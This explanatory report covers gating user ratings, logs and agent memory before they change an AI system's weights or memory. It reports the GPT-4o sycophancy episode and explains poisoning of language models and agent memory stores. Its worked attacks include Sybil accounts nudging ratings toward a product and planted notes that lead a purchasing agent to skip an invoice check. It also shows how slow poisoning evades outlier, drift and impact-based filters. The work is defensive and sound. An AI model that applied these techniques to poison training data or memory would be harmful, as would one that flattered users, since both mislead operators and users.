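# Gating data from deployment before it changes an AI system's weights or memory

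## How deployed systems learn from use, and where a gate can sit

Many AI systems keep changing after release. A company that runs a chat assistant collects ratings and conversation logs and trains the next version of the model on them. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, saves notes in one session and reads them in later ones. Deployment-derived data is anything a system collects while in use and may learn from, including ratings, logs, users' edits, tool outputs and retrieved documents. Developers want this data because it shows what people ask for and where the system fails. But much of it comes from strangers, who can supply data to teach the system something its operator does not want, which is called poisoning. A gate is a check on such data before it causes a lasting change. It decides whether an item may be used,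 when, and how much influence it has.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that experience can affect a language model's later output only through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or its context, the text in front of it when it answers. Retained text helps with the very next task and leaves the weights unchanged, but it takes up limited space in the context. Weights don't take up that space, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. In the paper's experiments with a small model on 109 tasks, replaying past attempts in the context raised the mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Given gains of that size, developers are unlikely to stop their systems from learning from use for the sake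 of safety.

The larger difference for security is how many users a change affects. Retraining usually changes the model that every customer shares, while a memory write usually affects one user or one organization. But a developer can train an adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of an unchanged model) for a single customer, and a company can let all its staff share one memory store.

### How common learning from use is in late 2026

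The slow form of learning from use is ordinary practice. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version), OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data by default. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on data from individual plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless users opted out. The data GitHub may collect includes suggestions that a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Policies like these state what data a company may use, not how much of it reaches a model.

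Fast learning is rarer. Most providers train on static datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Their own company, the code editor Cursor, releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 staff, raised $45 million to sell a platform that retrains open models on customers' production feedback, and that Nvidia and Harvey are among its clients. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a research prototype that stores an agent's live interactions in a buffer, trains an adapter on them and loads the adapter straight into the running service. As published, the prototype does not test an update before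 using it.

Memory needs no retraining and has spread more easily than weight updates. ChatGPT can create memories from ordinary chats, and agent systems include a memory store in their basic design.

### From a rating to the weights

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights stay fixed after the developer deploys it, so a thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer does not immediately change the model. The change comes later, in the next round of training, which leaves time for a gate to screen the feedback first.

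OpenAI warns that when a user rates an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out, so a person who rates an answer may also be submitting text. At this first step, collection, an operator can check the item and also the account's age, whether it belongs to a real customer, and how much it has already contributed. The operator can also cap how much each account contributes to an update, though an attacker can respond by opening many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. The operator can also quarantine every item for a period before training on it, which leaves time for complaints to arrive or for a wave of similar items to become noticeable.

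Filtering comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists filters against hate speech, adult content and spam for text from the public web, along with steps to remove duplicates and reduce personal information. It lists no check for poisoned ratings, though OpenAI may well run one without disclosing it. A filtering gate typically gives each item a suspicion score, such as its distance from typical items, and rejects any item that scores above a fixed level, called the per-sample threshold.

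Aggregation combines individual ratings into a statistic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings as one more reward signal. Gates at this point act on the batch. The operator can limit how much any one user adds to the total, reduce the weight of ratings relative to the other signals, or compare the batch with earlier ones to detect drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the model's behavior.

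That update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, with no known attacker involved. OpenAI believes that its changes, including the new signal, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A filter for malicious ratings would have caught nothing, because the problem came from the combined effect of honest ratings.

Training produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, which gives testers their first chance to examine the changed model's behavior. They can run it on a golden set (a fixed, curated test set that every updated model must pass), have experts talk to it, and release it to a small share of users first. Because these tests examine the model's behavior, they can in principle catch poisoned data that every earlier gate let through, but only if someone thought to test for its effect. After release, developers can still roll the system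 back to an earlier state, which took OpenAI around 24 hours in the GPT-4o case.

### From a document to a stored memory

Persistent memory is text or records that an assistant or agent saves outside the model's weights in one session and reads in later ones. A sentence in a document that an agent reads for its user can end up in this memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied how this happens in two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES.

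When an agent reads a document, the model receives the user's request, the document and its own earlier notes as one sequence of text, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. A gate at this step keeps outside text separate from what the user said, so the agent can still treat them differently when it decides what to save.

Dash and colleagues describe four triggers for extraction, the choice of what to save. The agent may receive an explicit instruction to remember something. A standing rule in the system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions) may direct it to keep whatever seems relevant. When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent may condense the history into a summary, a step known as compaction. After finishing a task, it may also turn what it did into a reusable procedure. In every case except the explicit instruction, the model's judgment determines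 what the note contains. Laundering also occurs during extraction, when the agent rewrites a sentence from a stranger's document as its own note and nothing in the note shows where it came from. The remedy is provenance, a record of where an item came from and which earlier items it derives from. The system has to attach this record during extraction, or the information is lost.

The note then goes into storage, typically with no check after the decision to save it. A gate could screen the note with a classifier, hold it for a while, or ask a person to review it. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a vendor's demonstration on synthetic data, uses human review. A user complained that an order count looked too high, and a model drafted a possible lesson from the complaint. The lesson entered the shared store only after the person responsible for the data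 confirmed that rows with a certain label were test orders. When a second user asked about a different period, the agent correctly answered 5,451 orders; without the memory, it answered 5,734. One user's complaint improved another user's answer in this case, but a complaint could also make answers worse, and the reviewer is the main safeguard against that.

The agent may retrieve a stored entry and act on it weeks later. HERMES loads its memory into every new session automatically, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls for a search. Of the malicious entries that had reached storage in tests by Dash and colleagues, an average of 64.70% influenced a later session on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a gate could be useful at retrieval, where it could withhold or rank down notes of doubtful origin. A last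 gate can sit at the action itself and stop a remembered note from authorizing a payment, for example. An operator can also roll back memory by deleting an entry and everything derived from it, if provenance records make that material traceable.

### Slow, distributed poisoning

An attacker who knows about these gates will avoid sending anything conspicuous. Let *s*(*x*) be the suspicion score of an item *x* and *τ* the per-sample threshold, so that an item passes when *s*(*x*) < *τ*. Poisoning is slow and distributed when the attacker spreads it over many items, sources and days so that every poisoned item passes, but learning from all of them together makes the system do something the attacker wants that it would not otherwise have done. The poisoned items need not be false or offensive, and each may be acceptable for an honest user to send.

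According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, most demonstrations of memory poisoning so far have come from security researchers, and attackers do not yet use it widely. Rob O'Connor of the IT firm Insight, quoted in the article, expects attempts "distributed across multiple interactions to avoid detection".

Two invented attacks serve as illustrations.

**Attack A** works by changing the model's weights. Over 100 days, an attacker uses 50 accounts to submit 250 ordinary-looking ratings of a chat assistant's answers. Each time, the attacker prefers the acceptable answer that is slightly more favorable to a certain product. Each account submits five ratings, or one every 20 days, and together the accounts submit two or three a day. If the operator collects 1,000,000 ratings in the same period, the attacker's share is 0.025%. That small share is not reassuring by itself,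 because experiments on training data suggest that the number of poisoned items can matter more than their proportion.

**Attack B** works through the agent's memory. Over a month, one agent in a company's purchasing department reads five documents, each with one harmless-looking statement about how the company handles invoices from a certain supplier. None of the statements is an instruction to do or remember anything. Together in the memory store, they appear to describe an established practice of skipping a check.

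Measurements by Dash and colleagues give a rough idea of attack B's chances. They tested what they call weak-signal attacks, whose payloads contain no suspicious pattern. When the payloads were invented facts, OpenClaw stored 8.33% of them and HERMES 64.50%. If five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 35% of the time on OpenClaw and 99% on HERMES. All five would succeed about 11% of the time on HERMES and practically never on OpenClaw, so the attack's chances depend heavily on whether it needs every piece. Independence is also doubtful, because repetition helps an attacker. In separate tests that repeated the same claim across the inputs, sometimes in paraphrase, compaction treated the repetition as a sign of importance, and the success rates were 45.10% on OpenClaw and 85.17% on HERMES. However, statements made a month apart would seldom appear in the same context,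 so repetition would help attack B only if the agent also condensed its older notes. All these figures come from agents running on a single model.

### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

When poisoned items are rare, a stricter detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 250 of 1,000,000 items are poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned items and about 9,998 clean ones, so only about 2% of the roughly 10,200 alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need some 340 hours to check them all. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean item in 4,400.

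Those assumptions are generous. The best off-the-shelf screen that Dash and colleagues tried on memory attacks caught 67.67% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1.00%, but it caught only 42.5% of the weak-signal attacks. Ratings are a different kind of data, so the comparison is rough, but with the 42.5% and 1.00% rates in the same calculation, the detector would catch 106 of the 250 items and miss 144, and about 1% of its alarms would be real.

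An operator could skip the review and discard everything the detector flags. This is reasonable for ratings, and it partly weakens the calculation, since losing 1% of the data sounds bearable. But the loss is unlikely to be spread evenly. A detector that flags unusual items will tend to discard rare languages, odd tasks and uncommon complaints, which are among the things that learning from use is supposed to pick up. The loss is more visible in memory, because users have to restate any real preference that was discarded.

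Against slow, distributed poisoning, the detector catches none of the poisoned items instead of 90%, because by definition each one scores below the current threshold. Lowering the threshold helps only to the extent that poisoned items still score higher than honest ones. If the attacker makes the two sets of scores indistinguishable, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the poison also flags 90% of the honest data, around 900,000 items. To stop such an attack, a gate needs evidence beyond the content of a single item: who sent it, when, what else arrived with it, where it came from, or what the system does after learning from it.

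### Three questions for every gate

What signal does the gate use? How many accounts, or how much time, money or careful wording, does an attacker need to get past it? And how does it burden honest users, whether through lost contributions, delay, extra confirmations or reduced privacy?

A per-sample threshold checks the content of each item, so an attacker has to word items carefully, and honest users lose any contributions the detector wrongly flags. Attacks A and B need almost no such care. A per-user cap instead counts contributions from each account. If an operator allowed five ratings per account in 100 days, attack A would still get through, but it would need at least 50 accounts. The operator would also discard the excess ratings from any honest user who rates more than about once every three weeks.

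## Outlier and drift detection in a network monitor poisoned over weeks

Network security researchers studied slow poisoning years before companies trained chat assistants on user ratings. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested poisoning attacks on a monitor that checks a large computer network for unusual traffic, then built a defense. The monitor learns what normal traffic looks like from the network's own traffic, so anyone who can send traffic can influence what it learns. It is far simpler than a language model, but its operator also retrains it on recent data from use, after a filter removes whatever looks suspicious.

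### The detector and the traffic it learned from

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an overview by several of the same researchers, describes the experiments on a backbone network called Abilene. In each time interval, the detector receives the traffic volume on each of 54 links. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, partly because data travelling between two cities crosses several links, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the combinations of measurements along which the data varies most. It treats the part of the traffic that the patterns can reproduce as normal, and raises an alarm when the rest, called the residual, is large.

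A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, usually leaves a large residual. An attacker can prepare for the flood by sending uneven amounts of chaff, or harmless extra traffic, along the same route. PCA bases its normal patterns on how traffic varies, so retraining on the chaff tilts one of those patterns toward that route. When the flood comes, the tilted pattern accounts for much of it and the residual stays small. The attacker in these experiments could only add traffic, not delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

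### Sudden and gradual poisoning

In the sudden version of the attack, all the chaff arrives within a single week of training data. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who knew only the current traffic volume on the link where the chaff entered could raise the miss rate to 28% with chaff that increased average link traffic by 10%.

The gradual version is called the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating slowly. The attacker sends slightly more chaff each week. Huang and colleagues describe tests with weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. Every week the operator retrained the detector on the previous week's traffic, after deleting everything the current detector had flagged. This deletion is a sensible gate, but the detector doing the filtering is also the model under attack. The first week's chaff is small enough to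 pass. Retraining on it makes the detector slightly more tolerant, so more chaff passes the next week. This repeats until the attacker stops the chaff and launches the flood.

Growth of 5% or 15% a week substantially raised the share of missed floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do the same but was harder to notice. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, 2008), an early report on the same work, put the chance of evading the detector at 50% after three weeks of 5% growth. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) described similar limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers.

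Rubinstein reported that using more principal components did not protect the detector. The team's chosen defense, also named Antidote, changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds patterns with a large variance, which a few extreme readings can dominate because variance squares each deviation from the mean. Antidote uses a variant called PCA-Grid, which instead finds patterns with a large median absolute deviation, the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the variance rises to about 1,254, while the median absolute deviation is still 1. The team also replaced the rule that sets the alarm threshold with one that outliers affect less.

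According to Huang and colleagues, the new method substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisoned training data. But a median protects only against a minority of extreme readings. If an attacker can shift most of the readings a little, the median shifts with them. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2011 that how to retrain models securely "remains an open issue", because repeated retraining can turn a weak attack into a strong one.

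### How small steps move a running mean

The mechanism can be described exactly for a simpler detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. This detector stores the mean *c* of its training points and accepts a new point *x* if *x* lies within a fixed radius *r* of *c*. It then updates the mean to include each accepted point.

Suppose that the detector keeps a window of *n* points, and that each new point takes the place of an average one. The mean then changes as follows:

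*c*(new) = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target that lies outside the radius. The best choice for *x* is the point on the boundary in the direction of the target. Then *x* − *c* has length *r*, and the mean moves by *r*/*n*. The boundary moves by the same amount, so the next poisoned point can lie *r*/*n* further out and still pass. After *i* such points the mean has moved by *ir*/*n*, so moving it by *r* takes *n* points, or 1,000 for a window of 1,000. The last of them lies almost 2*r* from the original mean, where the original detector would have rejected it.

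If the detector instead keeps all its starting points and averages every new one with them, each poisoned point counts for less than the one before. The total movement is

*r* × (1/(*n*+1) + 1/(*n*+2) + … + 1/(*n*+*i*)), which is at most *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

For a movement of *r*, the logarithm must equal 1, which gives *i* = (*e* − 1)*n*, or about 1.7*n* points, compared with *n* against the fixed window. To move the mean by five radii, the attacker needs 5*n* points against the fixed window and about 147*n* against the detector that keeps everything.

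However, keeping all the data also makes the mean slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic. If normal traffic shifts to a new level, the mean gets only halfway there by the time the detector has collected as many new points as it had old ones. A detector with two years of data would need two more years to get that far. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov regard unlimited memory as impractical and a large fixed window as a compromise.

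They also looked at which old point the window should drop. If it drops a random one, the attacker's average progress matches the formula above. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the window varied, but in simulations the mean still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. In data with many dimensions, it moved even faster than under the simple rule.

An attacker rarely has to move the mean by a whole radius. Kloft and Laskov trained the drop-the-nearest version on 250 real requests to a research institute's web server, then tried to make it accept 20 known exploits (inputs that take over vulnerable software). The attacks succeeded after about 5 to 88 replacements, equal to 2% to 35% of the number of points the detector started with.

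### A limit on the attacker's share

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice honest data arrives too, and it pulls the mean back. Let ν be the fraction of new points that come from the attacker, and let *d* be the distance the mean has already moved. At each step, the attacker pushes the mean outward by ν*r*/*n* on average. The honest points, which still center on the original mean, pull it back by (1 − ν)*d*/*n*. The pull grows with the distance, and the two forces balance when

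*d* = *r* × ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected movement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 of a radius. By their formula, the mean covers 61% of that distance by the time *n* points have arrived, honest and poisoned together, and 94% after 3*n*. From then on, patience gains the attacker almost nothing. If the target requires a larger movement than the limit, the attack fails. (One sentence in the paper prints this last inequality the wrong way round, but the experiments use it correctly.)

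An attacker therefore can't defeat this detector just by moving slowly, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the mean moves, honest points on the far side start to fall outside the radius, and the detector loses some of the data that was pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the rate at which the detector rejects honest points and returning the detector to a safe earlier state if that rate exceeds some level α. With α at 0.5% and the attacker's share still at 5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 of a radius. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, so that the rate can be estimated reliably.

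The second assumption, that honest data stays centered where it started, is harder to defend. If the data drifts, it stops pulling toward the original mean, and the limit no longer applies.

In tests on web traffic, the 20 exploits lay outside the boundary by 0.058 to 0.179 of its radius. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic to get them accepted. In simulations with the most distant exploit, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%. On a busy website, that much traffic would be expensive to generate.

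Attack A's 250 ratings are only 0.025% of the total. If a single running mean summarized all the ratings, the attacker could move it by no more than 0.00025 of a radius. But if the operator keeps a separate mean for each kind of product, and only 5,000 ratings concern the kind the attacker is promoting, the attacker's share is 5% and the limit is 200 times as large. The bound protects the operator only if the attacker's share is limited within the data that determines the behavior under attack, and a small share of the total doesn't guarantee that. Sybil accounts make the attacker's share harder to measure. A language model doesn't learn by averaging points, so the formula can't be used to calculate a safe percentage for one.

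### Attacks built to pass outlier filters

An attacker may not need weeks if the poisoned items can pass a filter together in one batch. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained simple classifiers on two public datasets, one to detect spam in Enron emails and the other to separate positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. They added poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. Although filters screened the data before training, test error rose from 3% to 24% for Enron and from 12% to 29% for IMDB.

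The study covered five kinds of filter. One discards examples far from the average of their class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. A third discards examples that an initial version of the classifier fits badly. The fourth resembles the network monitor's test because it finds the main patterns in the data and discards examples that deviate from them. The last discards any example whose nearest neighbors are far away.

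Koh and colleagues got past these filters in two ways. They placed many poisoned examples close together, so the filter that checks for near neighbors accepted them although the whole cluster lay far from the honest data. For filters that depend on broad averages, they used optimization to find the most damaging examples that the filter would accept. The filters did stop the older attacks that Koh and colleagues ran, which took no account of filters, so outlier detection has some value against careless attackers.

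The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, whereas someone rating a commercial assistant's answers knows very little about the rest of the training data. The attacker also faced only automatic filters, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned example might look strange to a human expert. An operator could search for tight clusters of near-identical items. That might stop the attack as published, but an attacker who expected the search could require the poisoned examples to pass it.

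### When a filter on a stream holds

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out conditions under which filters stop such attacks. They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights change by a small step after each new example. An example with a positive label pushes the weights in the direction of its features, and one with a negative label pushes them the opposite way. The attacker wants to bring the weights to some chosen target. Whether this is possible depends on which pushes the filter lets through:

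- If the filter admits pushes that lead straight toward the target, including very small ones, a simple attack succeeds quickly. The small pushes matter because they let the attacker adjust each step. To get ten times closer to the target, the attacker needs only a fixed number of extra examples.
- If every push that the filter admits lies inside a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and no point of that region lies in the direction from the starting weights to the target, the attack can't reach the target with any number of examples.
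- If the filter admits pushes toward the target but no very small ones, the outcome varies from quick success to impossibility.

A limit on the size of each example is always a weak defense because it leaves every direction open. A filter on the distance from the class average is weak when its threshold is loose enough to admit examples near zero, but it resists attack if the threshold is tight and both class averages push away from the target. The slab defense, which measures distance only along the line between the class averages, resists under similar conditions and did best in the experiments. In some tests it was still in the range where attacks fail when it kept only 70% to 80% of the clean examples. That is strong protection, but honest users lose 20% to 30% of their contributions at that setting.

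The harm from poisoning also depends on how difficult the task is. Wang and colleagues constructed two artificial cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, each clean example contains everything the model needs to learn, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. In the second, the model has 10,000 separate facts to learn and each clean example teaches only one, so the attacker can almost always cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. On real data, poisoning likewise did the least harm on a small medical dataset with nine features and the most on film reviews. Much of what a chat assistant learns from use is closer to the second case, because each rare subject gets few honest ratings to correct a false lesson.

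Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found that attackers did significantly more damage when they took the order of the data into account. Models whose update steps shrank rapidly during training were more vulnerable.

All these classifiers are small linear models, and most of the attacks aimed to ruin their accuracy. Making a large language model slightly favor one product is a different goal, which might be easier to reach and is harder to notice. The experiments show that an operator can't assume a filter works just because it catches ordinary outliers, but they don't measure how often filters on chat ratings fail.

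### Last week's data or a fixed baseline

The slab defense had an advantage over the network monitor because Wang and colleagues set their filters once, on clean data that the attacker could not touch. Koh and colleagues computed theirs from data that already contained the poison, and the network monitor learned what counted as normal from the previous week's traffic.

Let *m*(*t*) be any quantity that an operator measures in week *t*. A gate with a moving baseline raises an alarm if *m*(*t*) differs from *m*(*t* − 1) by more than δ. An attacker who shifts the quantity by δ each week can therefore move it by *T*δ over *T* weeks without an alarm. A gate with a fixed baseline compares *m*(*t*) with the original value *m*(0), so it detects any total shift larger than δ, however long the shift takes.

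Suppose a link carries 100 units of traffic and an alarm sounds when traffic changes by more than 10%. If an attacker increases traffic by 1% a week, a detector that compares each week with the previous one measures only a 1% change each time and never sounds the alarm, though the link carries about 130 units after half a year. A detector that compares each week with the original 100 units sounds the alarm in week 10, when traffic reaches 110.5 units.

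But if the traffic grows by 1% a week because the network has more users, the same alarm sounds in the same week and every week after that. The operator then has to adopt a new baseline or ignore the alarm. Each new baseline allows another 10% of unnoticed movement, so an attacker can hide within legitimate growth and wait for the operator to reset the baseline. The operator should therefore decide on a reset using evidence from outside the measurement, such as which senders account for the increase. Using both a moving and a fixed baseline helps somewhat, because the moving one catches sudden jumps and the fixed one catches accumulation, but neither can identify the cause of a slow change.

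Operators can apply the same comparison to many quantities, from the opinions in user ratings to signals inside an updated language model. In attack A, 250 of the 5,000 ratings on the attacker's kind of product are poisoned. If honest users choose the answer more favorable to that product half the time, the poisoned ratings raise the share of favorable choices from 50% to 52.5%. On a single day, with about 50 such ratings, chance alone typically moves the share by 7 percentage points, so a daily comparison cannot detect the attack. Over the full 100 days, chance typically moves it by only 0.7 points, so a 2.5-point shift stands out against a fixed baseline.

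An operator would have to keep such a statistic for every product, and still would not know whether the attacker or a better version of the product had caused the shift. Requiring a larger shift before an alarm would reduce the false alarms but miss attack A. The operator could check whether a small group of accounts produced the change, but attack A's accounts rate so seldom that they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary occasional users.

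Attack B gives a detector even less to measure. Five notes in one company's memory store are too few to form a trend, and a store meant to record new business practices has no fixed baseline for its entries to match.

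## Impact tests and per-user limits in spam filters trained on user reports

Strangers write much of the data that a spam filter learns from. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. They then tested a gate that screens emails by how much worse the filter performs after learning from them, rather than by how unusual they look.

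### How poisoned emails damage SpamBayes

SpamBayes sorts email into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". It learns a spam score for each word from labeled examples. Apart from some smoothing for rare words, the score is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word that appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in no spam scores 0. If the filter then trains on 100 more spam emails that all contain it, the word's score rises to about 0.91. The filter combines the scores of an email's most informative words to classify the email.

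Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organization retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. The filter always trains on the attacker's emails with the correct label, spam.

In the dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate them with spam. One version used 90,000 words common on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would switch off a filter that bad, which would let the spammer's advertisements through.

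The focused attack tries to block one specific email. A contractor might send a customer spam naming competing companies, their products and their employees, so that the customer's filter later hides a competitor's bid. In tests with 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

### Testing the effect of one email

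The gate that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), works as follows:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing training mail and train a filter on them.
2. Train a second filter on the same 20 emails plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on 50 other labeled emails and count the mistakes.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if the average harm exceeds a threshold.

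If *T* is the small training set and *x* the candidate, the test measures

impact(*x*) = average of [errors after training on *T* and *x* − errors after training on *T* alone]

The effect of adding one email is measurable because the training sets are small. One email added to 20 makes up almost 5% of the training data, whereas one email among 10,000 would hardly change the filter.

Nelson and colleagues tried the test on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam emails. Every dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails that the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught all the attack emails without flagging any ordinary spam.

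The experiment was small and was reported as preliminary. Zero false alarms among 120 emails is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. All 120 emails were spam, so the result doesn't show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail. A legitimate email of a new kind could fail the test because it differs from the mail the filter was trained on.

RONI could not distinguish focused-attack emails from ordinary spam. A dictionary-attack email contains so many common words that training on it makes the filter worse at classifying almost any legitimate email, including the 50 in the test. A focused attack is meant to make the filter misclassify one future email, in this case the competitor's bid. Unless the 50 test emails happen to include something similar to that bid, the filters trained with and without the candidate email make about the same number of mistakes, and the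 candidate passes.

The test also depends on labeled mail that the operator can trust. Koh and colleagues point out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that an operator with plenty of it could train on it alone.

### Attacks made of small effects

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an attack designed to pass tests like RONI. In one experiment, the attacker wants a detector of malicious Android apps to accept a particular malicious app. The attacker takes harmless apps and adds to each a different set of a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker then discards any altered app whose estimated effect on the detector is too large. The remaining apps look like ordinary harmless software, but together they teach the detector that the malicious app's features are harmless.

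Half of these attacks succeeded. They used 77 altered apps on average, or about 0.09% of the training set, and barely changed the detector's overall performance. RONI often took too long to finish, but it could be run against 97 of the successful attacks, and it prevented none of them. A version that directly measures the effect on the attacker's target prevented 15%, but it requires knowledge that a real operator would not have.

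The target-aware version was also tested on another system, which uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. It prevented 40% of the successful attacks but cut the system's performance by about a third. Lowering the rejection threshold rejected more poisoned items but also more honest ones, and the attacker could respond by making each item's effect even smaller.

The researchers could not use RONI on an image classifier because it would have required training over 50,000 classifiers for each threshold. Using it on a large language model that learns from a million ratings would take far more computation. An operator would have to measure the ratings' effects on a much smaller model or estimate them some other way, and a small effect could be impossible to distinguish from estimation error.

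RONI also has a mixed record against attacks that try to do general damage. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested defenses for models that predict a number and found that RONI sometimes left the model less accurate than no defense did. In one set of results, it increased the mean squared error by 18.11%. Only the paper's own defense, TRIM, consistently did well. TRIM looks for a large subset of the data that a single model fits closely, so it evaluates data points together, whereas RONI tests them one at a time.

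Another option is to test everything from one source at once. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) did this for federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and send back their updated copies. The gate removes the copies that most increase the errors or the loss (a finer measure of how badly a model fits the data) on a validation set. This gate worked against the paper's attacks in some cases but not others.

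Attack A shows why grouping by source may not be enough. One account's five ratings are 0.0005% of the million the operator collects, so removing them would have no measurable effect. Removing all 250 poisoned ratings together might change how the assistant answers questions about the attacker's product, if the validation set contains such questions. But the operator would first have to know which 50 accounts to group.

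RONI might do better against attack B, because running an agent on test tasks with and without a new note takes much less compute than retraining a model. The first four notes might change nothing. If the fifth leads the agent to skip the invoice check, the test will expose it, as long as one of the test tasks involves an invoice from that supplier. But the first four notes would still be in the store, and the attacker could try again with a different fifth note.

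### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Gmail users can correct the spam filter with two buttons, "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam*, an early account by Google employees Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Google uses these reports to calculate a reputation for each sender and to learn new filtering rules. Many users rarely or never report anything, and many rarely check their spam folder for misfiled mail. Honest "not spam" reports are therefore scarce, which makes it easier for an attacker to outnumber them with false ones.

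According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who writes about Google's defenses as an insider, gives no figures for the accounts involved or the damage done. The attempts show that real attackers consider such poisoning worth the effort, but they don't show how well the defenses worked. The count may also miss slow, distributed campaigns, because it includes only attempts large enough for Google to notice.

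Bursztein recommends three countermeasures, one of which is to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The operator can cap the number of reports per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. For example, a user's first report might count as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. Five reports would then count as about 2.3 in total, and 30 as about 4.

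He also recommends comparing the newly trained filter with the previous one. In a dark launch, the new filter processes live mail alongside the old one, but its decisions don't affect what users receive. Because both filters process the same messages, a change in the mail cannot explain a difference between their results. The network monitor's operator, who compared one week's traffic with the next, could not rule out a change in the traffic.

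Retraining is meant to change some decisions, so the operator has to distinguish improvement from damage. Suppose the retrained filter and the previous one disagree on 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages, and 200 of those 1,000 come from a single sender. Someone should investigate, but because the overall disagreement rate is only 0.1%, the operator would notice the problem only by breaking down the disagreements by sender. The operator should also compare the retrained filter with an old, trusted version, because the previous filter changes with each retraining.

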